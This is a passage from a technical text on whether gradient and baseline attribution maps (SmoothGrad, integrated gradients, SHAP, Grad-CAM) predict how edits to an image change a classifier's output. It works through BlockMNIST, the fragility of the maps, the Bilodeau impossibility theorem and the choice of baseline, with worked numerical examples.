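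Averaging the gradients of noisy copies gives the gradient of their average score. A SmoothGrad map therefore predicts how an edit would change the average score in a neighbourhood of the photograph. How well it predicts the change in the photograph's own score depends on the size of the edit. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(500*x*) is a straight line with a small ripple. Its slope at *x* = 0 is 6, while the average slope over noisy copies with σ = 0.02 is almost exactly 1. If we add 0.1 to *x*, the score rises by 0.097, compared with predictions of 0.1 from SmoothGrad and 0.6 from the plain gradient. If we add only 0.0001, the score rises by 0.0006, which the plain gradient predicts correctly and SmoothGrad underestimates by a factor of six.

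SmoothGrad helps much less with saturation and curvature. For min(1, *x*) at *x* = 2, noise with σ = 0.5 puts about 2 per cent of the noisy copies below the bend at *x* = 1, so the averaged slope is about 0.02. The predicted fall from setting *x* to 0 is 0.05, but the actual fall is 1. For 4*x*(1 − *x*), the averaged slope at 0.4 is 0.8 at any noise level, because the steeper and shallower slopes on either side cancel out.

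The order of averaging and normalising also matters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes averaging maps after normalising them, and calls the result slightly less precise about the image itself than the plain gradient. If normalising takes absolute values, the fluctuations no longer cancel, and the average in the ripple example would be about 3.2 instead of 1.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately show what the network responds to, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still does not settle whether it does.

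### BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) asked in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* whether pixels with large derivatives matter more for the prediction than pixels with small ones. Nobody knows for certain which pixels matter in ordinary photographs, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they did know. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST collection, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with lines through it that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

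The experiment used a ResNet18 (a convnet) and an MLP (a simpler network without convolutions). It also included adversarially robust versions, trained on images that an attacker had altered within a set limit. All reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on new images. Blacking out the null block left the prediction unchanged for almost every image, so the classifiers were evidently using the digit.

Even so, the standard models' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust models' maps highlighted the digit but not the null block. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and covering parts of the image with small patches also highlighted the null block in the standard models, so the problem isn't limited to the plain gradient.

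Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps of standard models also mark places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top, and the standard models' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that, for a simplified dataset and an extremely wide network, at least one best-separating solution has a gradient that is equally large wherever the signal can occur and zero elsewhere. In a matching experiment, each input was a list of ten numbers with the signal in one of the first five places. Standard networks with 10,000 hidden units classified every test case correctly and gave all five places equal weight, while robust networks singled out the place that contained the signal.

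Predicting the effect of removing part of an input requires multiplying the gradient by the change in the input, *d*, rather than using the gradient alone. Suppose a classifier adds up the first five numbers of its input, and an input has a 1 in the second place and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is 1 in all five places, and the first-order prediction is exact for every edit. Raising the fourth number by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, just as raising the second does. Setting the fourth number to zero changes nothing because it is already zero, so *d* is zero there.

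The null block is a less clear-cut case, because blacking it out does change pixels. The derivative there can still be large even though blacking out the block left the predictions unchanged. Positive and negative effects may cancel, the slope may change on the way to black, or the logit may move without changing the predicted label. Shah and colleagues accept that the leaked pattern reflects changes somebody could make to the null block, such as drawing part of a digit there, but they object that viewers will take it to mean that the existing square matters.

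They also ran a test on real images, called DiffROAR:

1. Rank each image's pixels by the absolute size of the derivative.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top *k* per cent of pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom *k* per cent, with the rest set to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A random ranking would give about zero on average. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative when *k* was below 40 per cent, so the pixels with the smallest derivatives were the more informative. For standard MLPs, it was positive on photographs of house numbers and no better than random on pictures of clothing. On three more convnets, with *k* at 20 per cent, standard training gave about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and adversarial training gave about 15. Keeping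 the signs of the derivatives helped standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 when *k* was below 50 per cent, but adversarially trained models still did better.

DiffROAR measures how much information the pixels hold for a newly trained network, so it gives only indirect evidence of how the original network responds to an edit. When the test was run without retraining, which is closer to testing an edit, the standard ResNets still failed but the standard MLPs passed. Gradient maps seem more likely to predict the effects of edits for robust models, and *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that highly robust networks generally have clearer maps. But robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images in the DiffROAR experiments, and a map of a robust model does not show how a standard model already in use will respond to an edit.

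### Different maps for images that look the same

The curve 4*x*(1 − *x*) has the same value, 0.96, at *x* = 0.4 and *x* = 0.6, but its slope is +0.8 at the first point and −0.8 at the second. A gradient map can therefore reverse sign between two inputs that have the same score.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for this in a real convnet. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8. SqueezeNet's labels stayed the same. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the map used plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, another method that compares the image with a baseline.

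They then searched for image changes of limited size that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the label. These changes altered the map much more than random noise did. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one change moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. A supplier could misuse this technique to keep the highlights away from a printed marker on a scan, so a buyer should compute the map from the original file.

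Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the effect to curvature. If *H* is the table of second derivatives, a small change δ to the image changes the gradient by roughly *H*δ. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in the gradient. The researchers stress that the maps before and after the change may both be correct, since each describes the network's sensitivity at a slightly different image.

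An edit changes pixel values, as noise does. If noise of 8 levels reshuffles the top pixels, the ranking of individual pixels isn't reliable for an edit of that size. Regions may be more dependable, because random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps in these experiments, and a sum over a region can stay steady while the pixels within it change rank.

Shah and colleagues summarise later work that traces the instability to the network's geometry and tries to reduce it by smoothing or by variants of adversarial training. They warn against assuming that a stable map is accurate. A map that is the same for every image is stable but useless, and a correct map of an unstable network has to be unstable too.

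*Does Explainability Transfer?* measured stability on one convnet and seven models from the transformer family in 2026, using 1,000 photographs. Its score, Max-Sensitivity, rises as small input changes alter the map more. These are the results for plain gradients and SmoothGrad:

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convnet) | 0.770 | 0.242 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.692 | 0.699 |
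| Swin-B | 1.240 | 0.638 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.123 | 0.500 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.930 | 0.299 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.892 | 0.254 |
| MobileViT | 0.804 | 0.275 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.787 | 0.270 |

SmoothGrad was more stable on every model, and the convnet had the most stable maps with both methods. But several transformers were nearly as stable, so the high value for ViT-B/16, the oldest of these transformer designs, shouldn't be taken as typical of them. The experiment used only three altered copies per image and one random seed, and a few extreme images can dominate some of the averages.

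Faithfulness correlation in the same benchmark was near zero for both methods, at −0.006 and −0.005 on ResNet-50 and −0.027 and −0.004 on ViT-B/16. These values are weak evidence about first-order prediction, because the maps had already lost their signs. Attention Rollout, a method that traces how a transformer mixes information between patches, had the lowest sensitivity on ViT-B/16, at 0.090. But its highest point fell inside a box around the object only 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for a random point.

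### Testing how large an edit the prediction survives

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares a network's logits with their first-order prediction as an adversarial change grows. The two agreed very closely for small changes, and the prediction also gave a good estimate of the size at which the second class overtook the first, which is encouraging for predicting label flips. However, an adversarial change follows the gradient, so even a tiny one has a large predicted effect. Repainting a door may have a small predicted effect because the contributions of different pixels cancel, and the same amount of curvature would then cause a larger relative error.

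A user can run the same comparison on an ordinary edit by applying it in stages. At 10 per cent, each pixel moves a tenth of the way from its old value to its new one. Suppose the edit repaints the panels of the bus from yellow to blue, and the gradient predicts that the full edit will change the gap between "bus" and "truck" by −3.0. The actual changes here are invented:

| Share of the edit | Predicted change in gap | Actual change in gap |
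|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 10% | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| 25% | −0.75 | −0.58 |
| 50% | −1.50 | −0.86 |
| 100% | −3.00 | −0.70 |

With an original gap of 1.2, the gradient predicts that the label will flip 40 per cent of the way through the edit. The actual gap stays at or above 0.34 at all of these stages, so the label remains "bus". If the user accepts errors of up to 20 per cent of the actual change, the prediction is accurate enough at 10 per cent of the edit but not at 25 per cent. At 10 per cent the panels are still yellow, so the gradient can't be used to tell how the classifier would respond to a blue bus.

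The user should choose the tolerance before looking at the results. For a control edit, where the predicted change is close to zero, a fixed tolerance such as 0.05 logits works better than a percentage. Very weak stages also need care, because saving the image rounds pixel values to whole numbers, which can erase changes of less than half a level.

When there are thousands of candidate edits, it is worth first trying a few dozen edits of the same kind on different photographs to find the size at which the predictions begin to fail. The user can then use gradients only for edits well below that size. It also helps to recompute the predicted change, ∇*f*(*x*)·*d*, on several slightly noisy copies of each photograph. If its sign varies from copy to copy, the gradient is too unstable to predict even whether that edit will raise or lower the classifier's output.

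## Predicting edits from a map computed against a baseline

A first-order prediction fails for large edits because the slope changes along the way. Integrated gradients and SHAP account for large changes by comparing the photograph with a baseline, such as an all-black picture. Their maps therefore describe one large edit quite well, the one that turns the photograph into the baseline. Few users want to make that edit, so they need to know how well the map predicts others.

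### How the two methods divide the score

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline *b* to the photograph *x*. It averages the derivative for each pixel along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) d*t*

Here φᵢ is the attribution of pixel *i*, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes.

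SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the baseline and restores the photograph's pixels one at a time in random order. A pixel's attribution is the average change in the output at the moment when that pixel returns:

φᵢ = Σ over *S* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

Here *n* is the number of pixels, *S* is any set of pixels that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is its size. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that exactly the pixels in *S* come before *i* in a random order. The term *v*(*S*) is the average output when the pixels in *S* keep their values from the photograph and the others take theirs from the baseline.

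There are two ways to fill in the other pixels. Most programs, according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), draw them from other data without checking that they fit the pixels that stay. With photographs, this can put part of a bus into a picture of a kitchen. The alternative is to draw only values that are likely given the pixels that stay, but these likelihoods are much harder to estimate. The number of sets in an exact calculation also grows exponentially with *n*, so programs for images sample the sets or treat groups of pixels as single features.

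The discussion of infidelity used the two-pixel model *x*₁ + 2*x*₁*x*₂ at the image (1, 0.5). With a black baseline, restoring the first pixel and then the second takes the score from 0 to 1 to 2, so each pixel adds 1. Restoring the second pixel first leaves the score at 0, and restoring the first then raises it to 2, so the second pixel adds 0 and the first adds 2. SHAP averages each pixel's contributions over the two orders, which gives 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. Integrated gradients gives the same values here, but the two methods can disagree. For *x*₁²*x*₂ at (1, 1), SHAP gives each pixel one half, while integrated gradients gives the first pixel two thirds and the second one third.

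### Completeness and linearity

Both methods are complete, meaning their attributions add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for the baseline. If the baseline is a set of images, the average of their outputs is subtracted instead. For integrated gradients, completeness follows because the slope added up along a path equals the change in output. For SHAP, it follows because every order ends with the whole photograph restored.

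Both methods are also linear. If one model's output is the sum of two others, its map is the sum of their maps, and doubling an output doubles the map. Subtracting the "truck" map from the "bus" map therefore gives a map of the gap between the two logits, provided both maps use the same baseline. In the earlier bus example, the gap was 1.2. If a region's attributions in the gap map add up to more than 1.2, the map predicts that changing the region to the baseline will flip the label.

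Completeness guarantees that prediction only when the region is the whole image. In the two-pixel model, changing pixels to black has these effects:

| Pixels changed to black | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The attributions understate the effect of removing either pixel alone. Part of the score requires both pixels, so removing either one eliminates all of that part, but each pixel's attribution includes only half of it.

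### A negative attribution for a pixel that should be brighter

The predictions get worse when the edit moves the pixel somewhere other than the baseline. One example is a classifier with a single input and the score *f*(*x*) = 0.75*x*² − *x*, from the family of curves *ax*ⁿ − *x* that Bilodeau and colleagues used for their sign test. The score is −0.25 at *x* = 1 and 0 at the baseline *x* = 0. The slope is 1.5*x* − 1, which rises from −1 at the baseline to +0.5 at the input and averages −0.25 along the path. Integrated gradients therefore gives the input an attribution of −0.25. SHAP gives the same attribution, since a single input can be added in only one order.

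Raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 increases the score by about 0.058, from −0.25 to −0.1925. Someone who sees this negative attribution will probably conclude that the input counts against the class and expect the score to fall. The attribution does correctly predict the effect of setting *x* to 0, which raises the score by exactly 0.25.

The example works for a range of coefficients. For the curve *ax*² − *x* at *x* = 1, the attribution is *a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1, so they have opposite signs for every *a* between 0.5 and 1.

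An attribution of zero can mislead in a similar way. For the score *x* − *x*² at *x* = 1, the attribution against a zero baseline is 0, but lowering *x* to 0.5 raises the score by 0.25. So a supplier could show a map that gives the hospital's printed marker zero attribution, even though fading the marker would change the diagnosis.

### Two models with the same map

Suppose a second model's score is −0.25*x*. It has the same score as the first model at both the input and the baseline, so the two models have the same attribution.

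| Model | Attribution at *x* = 1 | Effect of raising *x* to 1.1 | Effect of lowering *x* to 0.9 | Effect of setting *x* to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75*x*² − *x* | −0.25 | +0.0575 | −0.0425 | +0.25 |
| −0.25*x* | −0.25 | −0.025 | +0.025 | +0.25 |

Someone who has only the attribution can't tell which of the two models produced it, and so can't tell whether raising *x* will raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim turned this observation into a general theorem, which they first circulated in 2022 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

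The theorem has three main conditions. The attribution method must be complete and linear. The user must be unable to rule out piecewise linear models with several pieces, which a moderately sized neural network can represent. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of values the edit covers. If the whole baseline lay inside that range, the user could already learn something about the model's behaviour there from completeness.

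For a single input, the construction starts with any behaviour for the model near the input, such as a steep rise. It then bends the function somewhere between this neighbourhood and the baseline so that the outputs at the input and the baseline differ by the required amount. Repeating this with a steep fall near the input gives a second model. In one such pair, both models output 0 at the baseline and −0.25 at *x* = 1, but the first dips to −0.35 at *x* = 0.9 and then climbs, while the second is at −0.15 at *x* = 0.9 and then drops.

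Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels. Suppose the score is a function of one pixel plus a function of all the others. The map is then the sum of the maps for these two functions, so changing the first function doesn't affect the second map. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved the step that completes the argument. If a method is complete and gives zero to any pixel the model ignores, then in a model that uses only one pixel, that pixel's attribution must equal the output at its actual value minus the output at its baseline value. The map therefore doesn't depend on how the function behaves between those two values.

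### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose a user reads the map and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether brightening a pixel will raise the score. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it is no. A person who ignores the map and says "yes" 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for anyone who guesses this way, whatever the percentage.

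Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for reading the map can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that sum to more than 1. The proof needs only the pair of models with identical maps. Suppose the rule predicts a rise from this map with probability *p*. That prediction is right with probability *p* for the model whose score rises and 1 − *p* for the model whose score falls. The rule can therefore guarantee a sensitivity of at most *p* and a specificity of at most 1 − *p* across all models. More elaborate rules, such as ones that use the sizes of all the attributions, don't help, because the two maps are the same at every pixel.

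This argument doesn't apply to the plain gradient. It is +0.5 for the first curve and −0.25 for the second, so it distinguishes them and predicts the right direction for both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a rule based on the gradient answers such questions correctly when the changes are small enough. Integrated gradients computes many gradients and SHAP runs the model many times, but the extra computation doesn't help here. Averaging over a long path mixes the slope at the photograph with slopes at images that look nothing like it, and the user can't recover the slope at the photograph from the average.

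How small the edit must be depends on the model. For 0.75*x*² − *x* at *x* = 1, the gradient predicts the right direction for any increase in *x* and for any decrease of less than two thirds. For a function with a fine ripple, it might be right only for changes smaller than a tiny fraction of one brightness level.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks in the class, so a rule could be right for 99 out of 100 networks that people train and still have no guarantee. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity provide no reason to trust maps from integrated gradients and SHAP for edits near the photograph, but it doesn't show that the maps are useless on a typical network.

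Bilodeau and colleagues tested small convnets on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. All the ROC curves stayed close to the diagonal, so the failure also occurs in typical networks, not only in specially constructed functions. Each dataset had at most 2,000 combinations of network, image and pixel, from ten networks, 20 images and ten sampled pixels.

The plain gradient did badly too, despite the proof in its favour. The changes went up to 10 per cent of a pixel's range, or about 25 brightness levels, which was evidently too large for these networks. This isn't surprising, since Ghorbani and colleagues had found that noise of only 8 levels reshuffled the highest-scoring pixels.

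The experiment edited only single pixels, so the effects were probably tiny, and their direction may be much harder to predict than the effect of repainting a door. This objection applies to the experiment but not to the theorem, which Bilodeau and colleagues extended to groups of features that change together, so making the edit larger does not by itself provide a guarantee. Whether the maps do better in practice on larger regions has to be measured, and the answer probably depends on how closely the edit resembles a change to the baseline. When Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from CIFAR-10 images, SHAP's infidelity was about a third of that of integrated gradients, so even two complete and linear methods can differ a great deal.

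### Replies and later results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shares this pessimism about ordinary attributions but disputes the cause. The result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires models with many straight pieces, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* proves failure for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that this is the bleaker result. It proposes maps that score groups of features, which can describe functions that a map with one score per feature can't. For the two-pixel model above, a score of 1 for the first pixel and another of 1 for the pair would predict all three rows of the table correctly.

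Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation adds anything to what the user already knows. Before seeing the explanation, the user can narrow the model down to those that would give the observed output for this input. The explanation rules out some of these. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, measuring complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

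This is consistent with the gradient's success in Bilodeau's proof. A gradient determines the direction in which the score changes at one point, and therefore within some small enough distance of it. But the user doesn't know that distance, and the function can bend immediately beyond it. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with straight lines that have tiny, steep wiggles, like the rippled line in the discussion of SmoothGrad.

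Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be low, and that SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Alternatively, a supplier could state that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input, not just at one point. A buyer who knows how fast the gradient can change could use the error limit *L*‖*d*‖²/2 from the previous section to decide how large an edit the gradient can predict. The proofs concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave the consequences for images to later work.

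Taimeskhanov and Garreau show what baseline maps have in common with gradient maps. They prove that any complete and linear method that gives zero to ignored features must produce the following, if the model is smooth:

attribution = gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

The remainder is zero for a weighted sum and can grow with the model's curvature. For 0.75*x*² − *x* at *x* = 1, the gradient times the distance from the baseline is 0.5 and the remainder is −0.75, so the curvature alone reverses the sign and the attribution is −0.25. If the curvature is negligible, a user can divide each attribution by the pixel's distance from the baseline to recover the gradient. Taimeskhanov and Garreau give an upper limit for the remainder, but the limit is proportional to the number of input values, so it will rarely be tight enough to use for a crop with 150,000 values. They conclude that completeness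 and the rule about ignored features are too restrictive, and build an alternative that keeps only linearity.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and a common version of SHAP, fit a simple approximation to the model. They differ in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in how they measure the error. On this view, a user should choose the method whose neighbourhood contains the planned edit. For integrated gradients, the neighbourhood is the line between the baseline and the photograph. If the baseline is black, an edit that brightens a pixel in the photograph isn't on that line.

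### Running the model instead of reading the map

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly. For the ten-pixel watermark discussed earlier, a developer sets a limit on the size of the edits, chooses how much movement in the output matters, and then follows these steps:

1. Pick a random edit to the ten pixels within the limit.
2. Run the model on the edited image and compare the output with the original.
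3. Answer "yes" as soon as one edit moves the output by more than the chosen amount.
4. Answer "no" if none has done so after a fixed number of runs.

A "yes" is always correct, because the developer has found an edit with the effect in question, but a "no" can be wrong if the influential edits are rare. This risk is limited if the output can't change faster than the input, which Bilodeau and colleagues assume for their figure of roughly 20,000 runs. Edits close to an influential one then also change the output substantially, so the influential edits can't all be at a single point.

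Suppose an edit moves the output only if each pixel lies in one particular half of its allowed range. Each added pixel then halves the share of random edits that work, so the number of tries needed rises steeply. With ten pixels, one random edit in 1,024 works, and about 2,360 tries give a 90 per cent chance of finding one. With 20 pixels, the same chance requires about 2.4 million tries. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, random search is hopeless without further knowledge of the model.

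The time needed for 20,000 runs also depends on access to the classifier. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second takes 20 seconds, while an online service that accepts one image a second takes more than five hours. That many runs are needed only for a guarantee about every possible change to the ten pixels. A person with one definite edit in mind needs one run, and a person who wants to know the effect of fading the watermark to various strengths can manage with perhaps 20.

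### How the baseline changes the answer

For users who can't run the model that often, the choice of baseline decides which edit the map describes. With *f*(*x*) = 0.75*x*² − *x* and the input still at 1, three baselines give three different attributions:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1/3 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2/3 | −0.33 | +0.08 |

Each attribution is correct about moving the input to its own baseline. The first implies that the score will rise, the second that it will stay the same and the third that it will fall. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* regards an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question the attribution answers.

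A black baseline suits edits that paint things black but matches most other edits poorly. Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's gradients, averaged along the path from the baseline, by the pixel's distance from that baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that the map therefore does not separate a pixel's importance to the model from its difference from zero. They also note that the path from a black picture starts among images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. The average of all ImageNet photographs is a uniform grey, so it is not a natural scene either.

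Some methods average over many baselines instead of choosing one. Expected gradients, for example, computes integrated gradients against many images, usually from the training data, and averages the maps. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on an alternative form of integrated gradients, says that averaging reduces the dependence on any one baseline and gives more stable maps. But the average may not describe the particular edit somebody is planning. The three attributions in the table average about −0.06, which doesn't describe a move to any of the three baselines.

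Recent measurements differ on how much the choice of baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with the convnet ResNet18. It reports DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
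| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score of ordinary integrated gradients nearly doubled when a blurred copy of the photograph replaced the black picture as the baseline. The other two methods take a different path from the baseline to the photograph, and each did best with a different baseline. The score of the spectral version, the paper's own proposal, varied least across baselines.

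*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found much smaller differences between plain colours when it tested its own variant of integrated gradients with twelve baselines. On EVA-02, a transformer, the deletion score (lower is better) was between 0.537 and 0.538 for all five plain-colour baselines, but 0.659 for a baseline made by shuffling blocks of the image. The effects differed between networks, with no consistent pattern across the twelve baselines.

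Neither experiment shows which baseline is best for predicting an edit. Insertion and deletion test how a map orders the pixels, not the size of the effects, and they also require a choice of replacement content. Picard and colleagues found that this choice changes which method ranks first, so a baseline may score well partly because it resembles the replacement content. A user can do better by starting with a baseline that looks like the content the edit will add, and by testing a few edits of the planned kind against maps computed with different baselines.

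### Medically meaningful baselines

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, discuss recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where a disease can show up as missing pressure waves. These areas have low values in the recording, so they match a baseline of zeros. As with the black cat on the sofa, integrated gradients therefore gives them almost no attribution, even though they are where the doctor needs to look.

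Suppose a healthy wave has a height of 0.8, the patient's wave has a height of 0, and the disease score is 1 − 1.25 × height. The patient's score is then 1. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is 0 because the patient's height equals the baseline. With the healthy height as the baseline, the attribution is (0 − 0.8) × (−1.25) = 1, which correctly predicts that restoring the wave to its healthy height would lower the score from 1 to 0.

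Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for a baseline. It must give the classifier little evidence for the disease, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. Blurred images and random noise fail the second condition. Scans of other patients usually fail the third because their anatomy differs. A counterfactual, here a version of the patient's image with the disease removed, can satisfy all three.

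They prove that a perfect counterfactual baseline confines the attributions to the pixels the disease changed, since every other pixel is the same in both images. For an imperfect baseline, they derive an upper limit on the map's error, proportional to the baseline's distance from the perfect counterfactual. A closer baseline has a lower limit, though its actual error could still be larger than a more distant baseline's. On a synthetic dataset where the perfect counterfactual was known, the maps got gradually worse as the baseline changed from the perfect counterfactual to two generated versions and then to all zeros.

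Two kinds of generative model supplied the counterfactuals for the medical images. One compresses the image and adjusts the compressed version until the classifier labels the result healthy. The other, a diffusion model, adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards a healthy result, without using the classifier. Geiger and colleagues report that, on three medical datasets, these baselines gave more faithful and clinically relevant maps than the usual ones, and better results than showing the counterfactual itself as the explanation. Their conclusion depends on how well the generator separates disease from anatomy. If the generator also removes a printed marker, the map will include the marker's effect.

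*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses real tissue for the same purpose. Its classifier processes each microscope slide as a collection of small patches, and for a slide with a tumour, the baseline patches come from slides without one. The paper rejects the dataset average as a baseline because it is closer to the more common class. It also rejects zeros because each patch is represented by a list of numbers, and a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning. The chosen baseline is realistic, but it comes from other slides, so the map compares two pieces of tissue and doesn't show what would happen if this patient's tumour were absent.

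### Using the edited image as the baseline

The same idea works for an ordinary edit if the baseline is the edited image. By completeness, the attributions then sum exactly to the difference in the classifier's output between the two images, and every pixel the edit leaves unchanged gets an attribution of zero. The sum is no longer a prediction, though, because the user must run the classifier on the edited image to check it. The map instead divides the known effect among the parts of the edit.

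*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) develops this approach for counterfactual explanations. It uses only the inputs between the original and a chosen counterfactual, and divides the change in output among the features and their interactions. Ordinary SHAP instead compares the input with a background set that may be unrelated to that change.

Suppose a new colour scheme for the bus changes the panels and the lettering, which lowers the gap between "bus" and "truck" by 0.7. Changing only the panels lowers it by 0.4, and changing only the lettering lowers it by 0.1. The Shapley rule averages each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made, giving 0.5 to the panels and 0.2 to the lettering. If the company then changes only the lettering, the attribution overstates the effect by a factor of two. Recording the interaction separately avoids this error by assigning 0.4 to the panels, 0.1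 to the lettering and 0.2 to the extra effect that appears only when both change.

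## Predicting edits from a region heatmap

A region heatmap marks part of the photograph without specifying an edit, so the user has to work out which changes to that part would move the classifier's score. A map computed against a baseline, by contrast, describes at least one edit, the change from the photograph to the baseline.

### How Grad-CAM works

The best-known region heatmap comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). The calculation has five steps:

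1. Run the photograph through the convnet and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* in the cell at row *i* and column *j*.
2. Compute the derivative of the class logit *y* with respect to each of these values, and average the derivatives over all *Z* cells of each feature map. This gives one weight per feature map: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).
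3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells.

Suppose the last layer has only four cells and two feature maps. One map responds to rows of windows and the other to an open load bed. The user wants a heatmap for "bus". The derivatives average 0.5 for the windows map and −0.4 for the load-bed map, and these averages are the maps' weights.

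| Cell | Windows | Derivative | Load bed | Derivative | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 0 |

The averaging in step 2 can put the cells in the wrong order. When an edit removes both features in one cell, multiplying each feature's value by its derivative in that same cell gives a better prediction. This predicts a fall of 0.8 for the top left cell and 1.0 for the top right, the reverse of the heatmap's order.

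The problem disappears in networks that end by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages, because all cells of a feature map then have the same derivative. Even then, the weighted sums divide the logit among cells of the last layer, not among pixels. Each cell's value depends on an area of the photograph much larger than the cell, so an edit under one cell also changes the values of neighbouring cells.

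Layer-wise relevance propagation also starts from a logit, but continues back to the pixels. It divides each unit's share of the logit among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit's value of 3 came from contributions of 4 and −1, and its share of the logit is 6, the two inputs receive 8 and −2. Several versions exist, some of which favour positive contributions. Ancona and colleagues showed that, in ReLU networks without added constants, one common version gives each pixel its value multiplied by its derivative. The total over a region is then a first-order prediction of how much the logit will fall if that region is painted black, with the same limitations as other first-order predictions.

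### The same place, different properties

Suppose a photograph contains a stop sign, a red octagon, inside a 64-by-64-pixel square. One edit replaces the square with a picture of the same sign in blue, and another replaces it with a red triangle. Both edits cover the same pixels, so a heatmap predicts the same effect for both.

The correct prediction for an edit depends on whether the classifier relies on colour or shape. Two classifiers might both have a feature map for red and another for octagons, active in the same cells. Each feature adds its weight to the "stop sign" logit when present and nothing when an edit has removed it.

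| | Classifier that relies on colour | Classifier that relies on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "red" | 5 | 1 |
| Weight of "octagon" | 1 | 5 |
| Total for the sign before scaling to cells | 6 | 6 |
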